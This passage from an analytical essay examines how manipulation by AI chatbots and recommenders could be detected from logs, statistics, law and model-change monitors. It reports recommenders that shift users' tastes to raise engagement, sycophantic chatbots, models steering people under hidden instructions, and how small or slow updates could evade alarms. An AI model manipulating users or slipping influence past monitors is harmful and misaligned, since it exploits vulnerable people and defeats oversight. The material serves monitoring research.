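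Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the method infers them from clicks. A neural network receives the lists of items that a user saw and the items they chose, and estimates the user's current tastes. Training adjusts the network until those tastes, fed into an assumed formula for how people choose, predict the next click. The trained network can then take the user's place. The new recommender offers it a list, it picks an item, its tastes shift a little, and the process repeats. Carroll and colleagues do the same with random recommendations and compare the results:

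distance = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item to the user's acquired tastes − its value to their safe tastes)

Suppose a recommender leads someone to watch ten angry political videos. They value each video at 8 with the tastes they have acquired, but would value it at 3 with the tastes they would otherwise have had. The distance is 10 × (8 − 3) = 50. If they had always loved such videos, both values would be 8 and the distance would be zero, however many they watched. This is an advantage over counting clicks, which gives the same result whether the recommender satisfied a taste or created it.

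Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Certain tastes made a user more predictable and so easier to engage. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender's goal | Value to acquired tastes (engagement) | Value to initial tastes | Value to natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
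| Long-term engagement and safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement did best by the usual measure, but with items that users would have valued at almost nothing under their original tastes. Adding safe shifts to its goal largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would accept. The reduction was about 14% when they trained the recommenders on the neural network's imitation of users.

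That imitation was good enough to rank recommenders but not to score them accurately. The recommender trained on it without safe shifts had an estimated total of 7.17 across the three values, but its true total was 3.36. A company could have used the method to choose between two versions, but a fixed threshold between those figures would have let the worse one through. These results also depend on simulated people, in a setting that the researchers chose so that a long-term recommender would manipulate them.

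*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* acknowledges that the natural baseline, how people would change without the recommender, involves an unstated value judgement. If people would have become more polarised without the recommender, a system that kept them moderate would count as interfering. "Without the recommender" is also ambiguous, since the alternative could be random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

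Choosing a baseline is even harder for a chatbot, because random replies would be useless. The practical baseline is the previous version, which A/B tests also use, but this assumes that the previous version was harmless. ChatGPT was already sycophantic before the April 2025 update, so the update would have looked better than it was when compared with the previous version.

### What people want to want

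Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find Carroll and colleagues' reasoning promising but reject the random baseline. They argue that a change is unwelcome only if the user doesn't want it, so a recommender needs information about people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recipe app that gradually led him to enjoy them would produce an unnatural shift that he wanted.

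The opposite case is also a problem for safe shifts. Someone may enjoy celebrity gossip and wish they didn't. A recommender that keeps serving them gossip without changing their tastes gets a perfect safety score, even though it maintains a taste they don't want.

People also care about how they change. Someone might be content with their new political views but object to having picked them up from a chatbot that was steering them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommender systems ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. A system could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them make corrections.

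This standard gives sensible answers in the three cases at the start. Most people want to understand fractions and remember their tablets, and most would probably not choose a chatbot that praised every idea. The standard's weakness, which Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, is that a system could also change people's meta-preferences. A flattering chatbot might convince someone that they need constant reassurance, and they would then approve of what it had done. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but it is an open question how easily a system could change them.

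Asking people before an update reaches them would reduce this problem, because the update can't yet have influenced their answers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking users how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. If the two answers conflict, I'm inclined to give the earlier one more weight when judging whether users were manipulated, though people sometimes learn to like things they didn't expect to. Ordinary logs contain neither answer, and a company has little reason to collect answers that might imply it should reduce use.

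### When looking good pays

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), by the economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, models why a company might profit from a change that its users would reject if they understood it. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user learns only slowly how good each one is. Some products have "glossiness", which makes them look better than they are, and AI lets the platform identify them.

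A simplified example with invented figures shows how the interests of a user and a platform can diverge. A plain product leaves the user $4 a month better off and earns the platform $3. A glossy product earns the platform $5 because people will pay more for it, but leaves the user $2 a month worse off. The user keeps the plain product for a year but drops the glossy one as soon as its surface appeal fades.

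| | Platform's profit over the year | User's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | $36 | $48 |
| Glossy product, gloss lasts two months | $10 | −$4 |
| Glossy product, gloss lasts ten months | $50 | −$20 |

The platform earns more by offering the good product if the gloss fades quickly, but more by offering the bad one if the gloss lasts ten months. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, AI similarly benefits users when glossiness is short-lived and lowers their welfare when it is long-lived. A larger range of products makes things worse for users, because the platform can offer more that are glossy but poor.

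For most of the year, the logs would show a loyal customer paying more than before. Chatbots probably create both false impressions that users soon discover and ones that they may not. A traveller learns on arrival that a hotel booking was false, but someone told that their poems are wonderful may not learn the truth for years, if ever.

### Detectors and changed minds

Checking a chatbot's replies for manipulative language would provide evidence that counts of user behaviour can't. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated detectors of such language also indicate how much people's beliefs change. Each of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and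 rated the statement again. In some conversations but not others, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer the person, either harmfully, for instance towards emotional dependence, or for their benefit. On average, ratings moved by about 16 points, up or down.

Shen and colleagues then used prompts from four earlier detection frameworks to give every conversation nine scores. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

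Shen and colleagues point out that the near-zero correlations don't show that the detectors fail to recognise manipulation. People can resist manipulative messages and be persuaded by honest arguments. The study counted belief change in either direction, whether or not GPT-4o had a hidden aim, and some of that change was probably reasonable. For example, one statement was that AI can provide emotional support, and a comforting conversation with an AI is relevant evidence for that. If manipulative language and belief change are largely separate, we would expect correlations near zero, and a company would need to measure both. GPT-4o also did all the scoring, so a different judge might have found more.

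Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, but even the best model was only slightly more accurate than guessing the average change every time. Its typical error was 20 points, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 22. The researchers attribute the correlations to the content of the conversations, but the first rating may have helped too, because a person who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up.

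The study measured beliefs immediately after a single chat, so it doesn't show which changes lasted. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), mentioned in the study, a hidden objective alone shifted people's decisions almost as much as explicit psychological tactics did. If that holds more widely, a chatbot could influence people without using much language that a detector would recognise.

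### Patterns that would add evidence

Some patterns in users' behaviour would make manipulation more likely, though each has an innocent explanation.

One possible sign of manipulation is an effect concentrated in susceptible users. Williams and colleagues' manipulative model singled out such users, so a company might look for updates that mostly affect people who seem lonely or distressed. But good products can also affect some users more than others. Medication reminders help forgetful people most, and heavy users are more exposed to any change, good or bad. A better test is to send the model the same request with different user backgrounds. If it tells most people to ring a friend but tells lonely people to keep talking to it, their greater need alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

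Covert influence should also weaken when people learn about it. A company could tell a random half of its users that the new version agrees with people more often than the old one did, and see whether the update's effect shrinks in that half. Shen and colleagues came close to such a test when they told participants about the hidden instructions at the end, but they had already collected the last rating. A third rating would have shown how much of the change survived. However, a warning can make people distrust good advice as well. Someone who learns that an app sends its encouraging messages automatically may stop finding them encouraging, even though the messages did no harm. An effect that persists could also still be manipulation, because people may keep a belief after learning how they came by it.

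Later regret is more direct evidence, but people often regret a result rather than the influence that led to it. Someone might regret taking a job at a company that then went bankrupt, even if a chatbot gave them sound reasons for taking it. Comparing regret between users randomly assigned to different versions helps, because bad luck should affect both groups about equally. But a version that encourages people to act might produce more regrets simply because it leads to more decisions, including good ones. An absence of regret is only weak evidence that there was no manipulation, since most of the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

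In the last pattern, engagement rises while considered approval falls. Considered approval is what people think of their use when asked about it later, away from the app. Guilty pleasures, products whose superficial appeal has worn off, and tax software in the weeks before a deadline all fit this pattern, and a strict tutor might too. When Bing made its search results worse, people worked harder at their searches, which was bad for them but hardly counts as manipulation.

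Finding several of these patterns together is not conclusive evidence of manipulation, because they can share another cause. If a news story brings many distressed people to a chatbot, the logs may show more activity among vulnerable users, more regret and less satisfaction, even if the chatbot treats everyone as it did before. Unlike random assignment, a before-and-after comparison would not rule out this explanation.

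### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act defines the kind of manipulation that the Act prohibits. The AI system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the aim or result of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

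The ban has applied since February 2025, and its wording hasn't changed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the same article in July 2026 only to add bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

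Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, "material distortion" means a substantial effect that goes beyond lawful persuasion. The Commission says that "purposefully manipulative" doesn't require a human purpose. The ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, for which the guidelines cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, or from human feedback that rewarded manipulation. Incidental manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban also extends to techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a technique doesn't have to be covert to be prohibited. Ashton and Franklin similarly hold that people can be aware of manipulation and understand how it works.

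A court might reject these readings. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Logs could support a case under this law, but they aren't required and wouldn't be enough on their own. The Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the effect on behaviour, and allows authorities to use evidence of a system's real-world effects. Authorities can also act before those effects fully occur, as long as they are likely. But an effect on behaviour doesn't establish that the system used a prohibited technique or that anyone suffered significant harm. When judging harm, authorities consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether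 it lasts. They disregard harm from outside causes that the provider could not have foreseen, such as trouble in a user's personal life. A chatbot that flattered people into visiting more often, with no further consequences, would probably be legal.

The law also sets no percentage threshold for a violation. Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average person in the group it targets, and the guidelines, drawing on consumer law, describe this as "not a statistical test". When a system tailors its influence to individuals, authorities can instead consider its effect on particular people. A rise of 0.35 percentage points in flagged chats could therefore accompany a violation if it reflected serious harm to a few users the chatbot had deceived, while a rise ten times as large could be lawful if it came only from the chatbot getting better at helping people with their problems.

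## How would an alarm threshold be set, and how often would it be wrong?

European law gives no figure for how far behaviour must shift before an AI counts as manipulative. A company monitoring its own logs still needs a rule for which shifts to act on. "Threshold" can mean three things in such a rule. A change passes a statistical threshold if chance alone would seldom produce one as large, a practical threshold if it is large enough to matter, and a normative threshold if it justifies calling the influence manipulation.

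A statistically clear shift may be neither important in practice nor manipulative. Sharma and colleagues found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of Claude conversations. They calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Suppose the rate rises to 0.080% after an update. Fewer than eight million conversations from each side of the date, or about two hours' traffic, would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Whether 4,000 more of these conversations a day matter in practice depends on what happens to the people in them. Judging whether the new model is more manipulative requires reading its replies, because the "severe" label covers invented information as well as confirmed delusions. A model that made up more references would raise the rate without manipulating anyone.

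### When every change is significant

The usual sample-size formula shows how little a large platform has to do to pass the statistical threshold. If a share p₁ of conversations is flagged before the update and p₂ after it, the number of conversations needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 allows for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real change of that size (its power). For a doubling from 0.076% to 0.152%, n is about 31,000, and the analyst would expect roughly 24 flagged conversations before the update and 47 after it. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day produces 31,000 in 27 seconds.

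The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but the same users return, so their conversations are correlated. Suppose each user contributes ten conversations, and the correlation between any two of that user's conversations is 0.3. The required number of conversations then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 115,000, which is still less than two minutes of traffic.

With one full day on each side, the same test could detect a relative change as small as 1.4%. Few pairs of days are that similar, so the test would flag most pairs as different even if the model had not changed. Small measurement errors would also be enough to trigger it. Sharma and colleagues first screened out irrelevant conversations with a cheaper classifier, which kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of a problem. If a new model's writing style reduced that figure to 80%, the measured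 rate would fall by 11% even if users' experiences had not changed.

Labelling is expensive, so a company might classify only a sample. A sample of 1.5 million conversations in each period, the size of the study's main dataset, would still be enough to detect a relative change of about 12%. Confounding and swings in behaviour that affect everyone on the same day are therefore usually bigger obstacles than the number of conversations.

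### What a daily series can detect

To allow for those swings, the analyst has to treat the day as the unit of data. Suppose the outcome varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2% of its average, after correcting for weekdays. The correlation between one day and the next is 0.7, and the analyst has thirty days on each side of the update. Because of the serial correlation, thirty days carry about as much information as 30 × 0.3/1.7, or 5.3, independent ones. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

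2% × √(1/5.3 + 1/5.3) = 1.23%

Multiplying the standard error by 2.8, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, gives a minimum detectable effect of about 3.4%, the smallest true change that the comparison would detect 80% of the time. If the analyst also fits a separate slope on each side and measures the jump between the lines, as in RDiT, the figure rises to about 5.5%, because the analyst must estimate the slopes from the same data.

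More users wouldn't reduce this daily noise much, and more days would help only slowly. Detecting a 1% change would take almost a year of data both before and after an update, and few chatbots go that long without another update. For rare outcomes, the assumed 2% noise may be too low. Counting error alone exceeds 2% if the company finds fewer than about 2,500 flagged conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, finding that many would mean labelling 3.3 million conversations a day.

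Comparing the minimum detectable effect with the practical threshold shows whether a study is worth running. If the company decides that a 2% change would matter, this design has only a 37% chance of detecting one. Because an estimate must exceed 2.4% to count as significant, every correct detection of a 2% rise would overstate its size. A finding of "no significant change" would be only weak evidence against a 2% change, so a company that reports one should also report what its design could have detected.

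### Setting the alarm from past dates

These calculations depend on a simple model of the noise. The company can instead run placebo tests on past dates and set the alarm at a level that few of the placebo jumps exceeded.

The threshold for such an alarm might have to be very high. In the website study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki, the placebo jumps averaged about 27%, but a threshold set at the largest of them would have missed the real jump of 82%.

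If the company sets the alarm at the largest jump among past placebo dates, it needs 19 such dates for a false-alarm rate of 5%, just as a synthetic control needs 19 donors for a p-value of 5%. With sixty-day windows that don't overlap, 19 dates require more than three years of history, and a product that changes every few weeks has hardly any sixty-day windows without an update. Overlapping windows produce more jumps but little extra information. The 5% is only an average over possible histories, and a company with 19 placebo dates has about a 14% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

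The company could instead base the threshold on the jumps at earlier updates that it believes were harmless. Unlike changes on quiet dates, these jumps include the usual effects of publicity and curiosity. But if the earlier updates had also made the chatbot more flattering, their effects would raise the threshold, and another update of the same kind would look normal.

### Why most alarms would be false

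If manipulative updates are rare, most alarms can be false even when the alarm's error rates are well understood. Suppose 2% of updates are manipulative, and the alarm goes off for 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 updates, it would go off for 16 of the 20 manipulative ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about one in four, would be correct. The table varies the other assumptions and keeps the detection rate (power) at 80%.

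| Manipulative updates | False-alarm rate | True alarms per 1,000 updates | False alarms per 1,000 updates | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% greatly improves the alarm, but an effect must then be larger to be detected with 80% power. In the thirty-day example, the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.4% to 4.2%.

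The calculation underestimates false alarms because it counts only those caused by noise. Many harmless updates also change behaviour, often because they improve the product. If 30% of the harmless updates change the measured outcome and the alarm catches 80% of those changes, there are about 270 false alarms instead of 49, and only one alarm in eighteen is right. Most of these false alarms would correctly detect a change in behaviour, and the mistake would be to treat that change as manipulation.

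Nobody knows what share of updates are manipulative. Experiments on persuasion show what current AI systems can do when someone asks them to persuade, but not how often an ordinary update makes a chatbot steer its users. For example, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against championship debaters and professional canvassers, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

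*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this ability has not translated into persuasion outside studies. If so, the true share may be well below 2%. But a lack of visible cases is weaker evidence of absence for covert influence than for, say, election campaigns, because people don't report what they haven't noticed and daily series miss effects of a few per cent. A company should therefore calculate its error rates for several plausible shares, as in the table.

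### Many measures, checked every morning

Testing more outcomes produces more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers rate three kinds of disempowerment potential and four amplifying factors. If the company tests each of these seven at the 5% level and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. Dividing the conversations into ten topics as well makes 70 tests and raises the chance to 97%.

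The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 70 tests, each must reach a level of about 0.07%, and the minimum detectable effect in the thirty-day example rises to 5.2%. This is stricter than necessary when outcomes move together, as attachment and dependence probably do. A company can avoid most of the loss of sensitivity by choosing one or two outcomes to test before the release and treating the others as clues to follow up.

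Testing the same outcome repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a team checks its dashboard every morning and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced looks at accumulating data, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 14% of the time, and with twenty looks, about 25%.

Sequential tests keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% across repeated looks at the data by setting a higher threshold at each look than a single test would need. In a common design by the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, with five looks, the result must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first look but only 2.04 at the last. The company can therefore stop the release within days if the change is dramatic, and it loses little power to detect a moderate change by the end. Other sequential methods let the analyst look at any time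 but require a somewhat higher threshold throughout. All of these methods need standard errors that account for serial correlation, and none corrects for confounders. If an advertising campaign began on the launch date, a sequential test could raise a false alarm over the campaign's effect, and sooner than a single test at the end would.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of updates. A company that releases 25 updates a year, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, should expect more than one false alarm a year.

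### What a wrong answer costs

A 5% false-alarm rate is only a convention. A better rule depends on what the company will do when the alarm goes off. Let K be the cost of acting on a harmless update and L the cost of failing to act on a manipulative one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p that the update is manipulative satisfies

p > K / (K + L)

Suppose the company would respond to an alarm by having two people read transcripts for a week, and that missing a manipulative update would be twenty times as bad as investigating a harmless one. The company should then investigate whenever p, the probability that the update is manipulative, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. An alarm that is right one time in four easily meets that threshold. Withdrawing a harmless model that millions of people rely on would do far more harm than investigating it. If that would be as bad as leaving a manipulative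 model in place, p has to exceed 50%, and the same alarm doesn't justify withdrawal.

Having reviewers read the transcripts can close this gap. If they recognise 80% of manipulative updates and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, they would confirm about 13 of the 16 true alarms and two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 84% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewers and the alarm tended to make the same mistakes, for example because both relied on the same classifier.

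A company pays for a delayed release, but most of the harm from a manipulative one falls on its users, and the company may even profit from their extra use. If the company chooses K and L, it has a reason to set the threshold too high.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

None of these error rates accounts for confounding, which more data cannot remove. Sensitivity analysis calculates how much hidden confounding would overturn a result, so the reader can judge whether that much is plausible.

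*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) presents a method for studies that assume parallel trends between an updated group and a comparison group. One version allows the groups to drift apart after the update by up to M times the largest drift between consecutive periods before it. The analyst reports the smallest M at which the confidence interval includes zero.

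Suppose a company updates its chatbot in one country. Before the update, the gap in flagged chats between that country and its comparison group never changed by more than 0.2 percentage points from one month to the next. In the first month after the update, the gap widens by 0.5 points. Ignoring sampling error, M would have to reach 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hidden drift to account for this change, meaning the drift would have to be two and a half times as large as any seen before. If the gap is still 0.5 points wider after three months, the drift has had three months to add up, so M needs to be only 0.5/(3 × 0.2), or about 0.83. Ordinary drift could then account for the whole three-month change, which makes slow influence harder to distinguish from drift than a sudden jump.

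The earlier months only show how far the groups drift apart when there is no launch. An M of 2.5 is therefore reassuring for an unannounced change to a system prompt, but much less so for a major release.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, deal with variables missing from a regression. Their robustness value is the share of the unexplained variation, in both the exposure and the outcome, that a missing variable would have to account for to reduce the estimate to zero. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error and d is the number of degrees of freedom (roughly the number of users), then with f = t/√d,

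robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

The method suits comparisons between users, such as a regression of behaviour on exposure to flattery. In a huge log, a tiny effect can be highly significant and still be easy to explain away. With a million users and a t of 10, f is 0.01 and the robustness value is about 1%. Chance would almost never produce a t of 10, but a trait such as loneliness could cancel the whole finding if it explained 1% of the variation in exposure and 1% of the variation in behaviour. With only a hundred users, the same t would give a robustness value of 62%.

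Analysts often judge such figures against variables they have measured. If age explains 2% of both exposure and behaviour, a missing variable half as strong as age would be enough to cancel the finding in the example. This comparison can be falsely reassuring. Without the experiment, an analyst of Facebook's ninth advertising campaign would reasonably, but wrongly, have dismissed the possibility of a missing variable five times as powerful as all the recorded data.

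With a single series and one update date, even a large robustness value does little to rule out confounding, because publicity that begins on that date and continues can explain all the variation in exposure.

### Influence that never sets off the alarm

A slow change may not show up as a jump. Suppose an update makes people rely on a chatbot a little more each day, so that requests for personal decisions rise by 0.1% of their original level daily. After thirty days they are up by 3%, but the average over those days is up by only about 1.5%, well below the 3.4% rise needed for detection in the daily series. After a hundred days the rise is 10%, but by then there may have been several more updates that could also have contributed to it.

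A series of small updates has the same result. Ten updates that each raise the outcome by 1% raise it by more than 10% together, but a test of each one would probably find nothing. A company could do this by accident, or deliberately to avoid the alarm. Engineers who know which measure the alarm uses may also keep adjusting a release until it passes, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone, and this selects for influence that the measure doesn't capture.

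A cumulative sum chart, which factories have long used to notice machines slipping out of adjustment, is better at finding small persistent changes. Each day the analyst adds the deviation from the expected level to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. If the analyst keeps updating the expected level from recent data, the effects of slow influence become part of it, but if the analyst fixes it at last year's level, the chart will also respond to new users, new habits and everything else that has changed since.

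Averages can hide a large effect when people move in opposite directions. If a chatbot begins to agree more strongly with each user's politics, half the users might move from 40 to 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other half from 60 to 65. The average stays at 50, but the distance between the groups grows from 20 points to 30. An alarm on the spread would go off but one on the average would not, so the company has to anticipate polarisation to choose a measure that detects it.

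Harm to a small group can be missed in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If an update made vulnerable people start 50% more conversations and left everyone else alone, total use would rise by about 0.17%, a twentieth of the smallest change the daily series could detect. A platform with a hundred million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 from this group, which is plenty of data to examine it separately. But the platform has to define the group before the update. If it identifies vulnerable people from later conversations, a chatbot that encourages people to talk about their troubles would appear to have created more vulnerable users.

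### The thresholds in use

Where a company draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable shifts depends on which mistakes it is willing to make. Carroll and colleagues measured how far the changes in taste caused by a recommender depart from a list of "safe" changes. They recommend investigating large departures and accept that some will be harmless, because no such list is complete. By their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement was 35% worse than one trained for immediate engagement. To turn that measure into a threshold, someone would have to decide how bad a score must be to trigger an alarm.

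Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation based on what a model can do rather than on what its users did. The threshold is one of the framework's "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially". The framework has no lower tier for manipulation, though it has one for significant but less than severe harm from some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons.

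Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, and reaching it prompts a closer assessment. This separates a low-stakes first warning from a high-stakes decision, which is broadly in line with the earlier cost calculation. However, if Google concludes after an alert that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original was badly placed, but outsiders can't easily rely on a threshold that moves after an alarm.

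Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested for this level. It recruited 610 people online; 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use, and the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared how far the two groups' opinions moved and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause. The chatbots had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant difference from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google says the results did not come near the alert thresholds, but it doesn't give those thresholds in its account of the manipulation tests.

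An experiment of this size also has a minimum detectable effect. If about half of people would sign a petition anyway, comparing groups of 421 and 189 can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Two successive models could easily differ by less than that, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the newer one is no more manipulative. In the same tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than its predecessor, even when not instructed to persuade.

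*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies by Google with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Success at manipulating people in one domain didn't predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. A single threshold for all topics would therefore be hard to justify. King warns that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Google still assesses new models for harmful manipulation, as its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows.

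The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the companies that sign it to manage several serious risks. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, harmful manipulation is one of four that need particular attention, and signatories must describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to real harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and keep adding safeguards until it is. Each company must therefore set a limit on acceptable risk, but the code leaves much of the judgement about where to set it to the company.

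No particular shift in user logs triggers either Google's capability level or the process in the code. Google's tests observe people's behaviour in experiments with recruited participants. Its framework lets monitoring after release inform further analysis but does not name any change in behaviour that would count as a warning. This is reasonable because a company has to judge a new model before release, when it has no logs from ordinary users. Random assignment in the experiments also gives Google a much clearer estimate of cause than a before-and-after comparison would.

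A capability threshold can miss influence that requires little skill. Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm. The flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 involved no such person, and telling people what they wanted to hear took little persuasive skill. A threshold based only on how far people's beliefs move could also flag a model that persuades them with accurate facts, since Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the AI systems' advantage to how quickly the systems can supply large amounts of information.

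## What would a credible monitoring system need?

An alarm tied to update dates is unreliable if some of the dates are missing. OpenAI didn't proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later acknowledged that its release notes had contained too little information. Even a company's own release calendar can miss changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

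### Asking the same questions again and again

Anyone who can use a chatbot can look for unannounced changes by asking it the same questions at regular intervals. Most chatbots vary their wording each time, so the analyst has to compare sets of answers rather than single ones.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe an automatic monitor that sends a model 800 short requests every few hours, using a fixed set of prompts. It turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, it then measures the energy distance between the earlier replies (X) and the later ones (Y):

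energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an X and a Y) − (average distance between two Xs) − (average distance between two Ys)

Suppose a prompt gets only "yes" or "no", scored as 1 and 0, and the share of "yes" rises from 50% to 80%. An earlier reply differs from a later one half the time, two earlier replies differ half the time, and two later replies differ 32% of the time. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. It would be zero if the share had stayed the same. The monitor adds up the distances for all the prompts, then shuffles the replies between the two periods many times to see how often chance gives a total at least as large. It combines the evidence from successive checks with a sequential test.

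When Leshin and colleagues tested this monitor on models they hosted themselves, replacing the model, compressing it or changing the software that ran it set off the alarm at the next hourly check. A small cut in the setting that controls randomness took 18 checks to detect. An alarm doesn't always mean that the model has been replaced. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

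Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. They send the model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely first words of a reply. This can detect a single step of extra training, and checking a model every hour costs about 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 connections to models for more than four months. At the six providers with the most frequent changes, they found 36 likely changes, or slightly more than one per connection per year. But only 23% of the connections they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the replies. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first, so a slight change in the model can change which one is more likely.

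### Shifts with and without an explanation

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models from July to November 2024, most of them almost every day. Some answers shouldn't have depended on the news, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, while others could have, such as predictions of the result. Eight of the models had no internet access, so a lasting shift in their answers had to come from the model or from how the researchers queried it.

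GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October. The researchers had requested "gpt-4o" without specifying a version, and between 2 and 3 October OpenAI switched that name from the May version of the model to the August version. As expected, the shift appeared only in GPT-4o.

Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause of an earlier shift, on 3 September, or of one on 24 September. The 3 September shift affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Two rivals are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day, especially since the researchers had requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models affected. The study switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so someone may have edited the code that sent the questions, which could have caused the shift. Anyone running such a monitor should therefore also record changes to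 the monitor itself.

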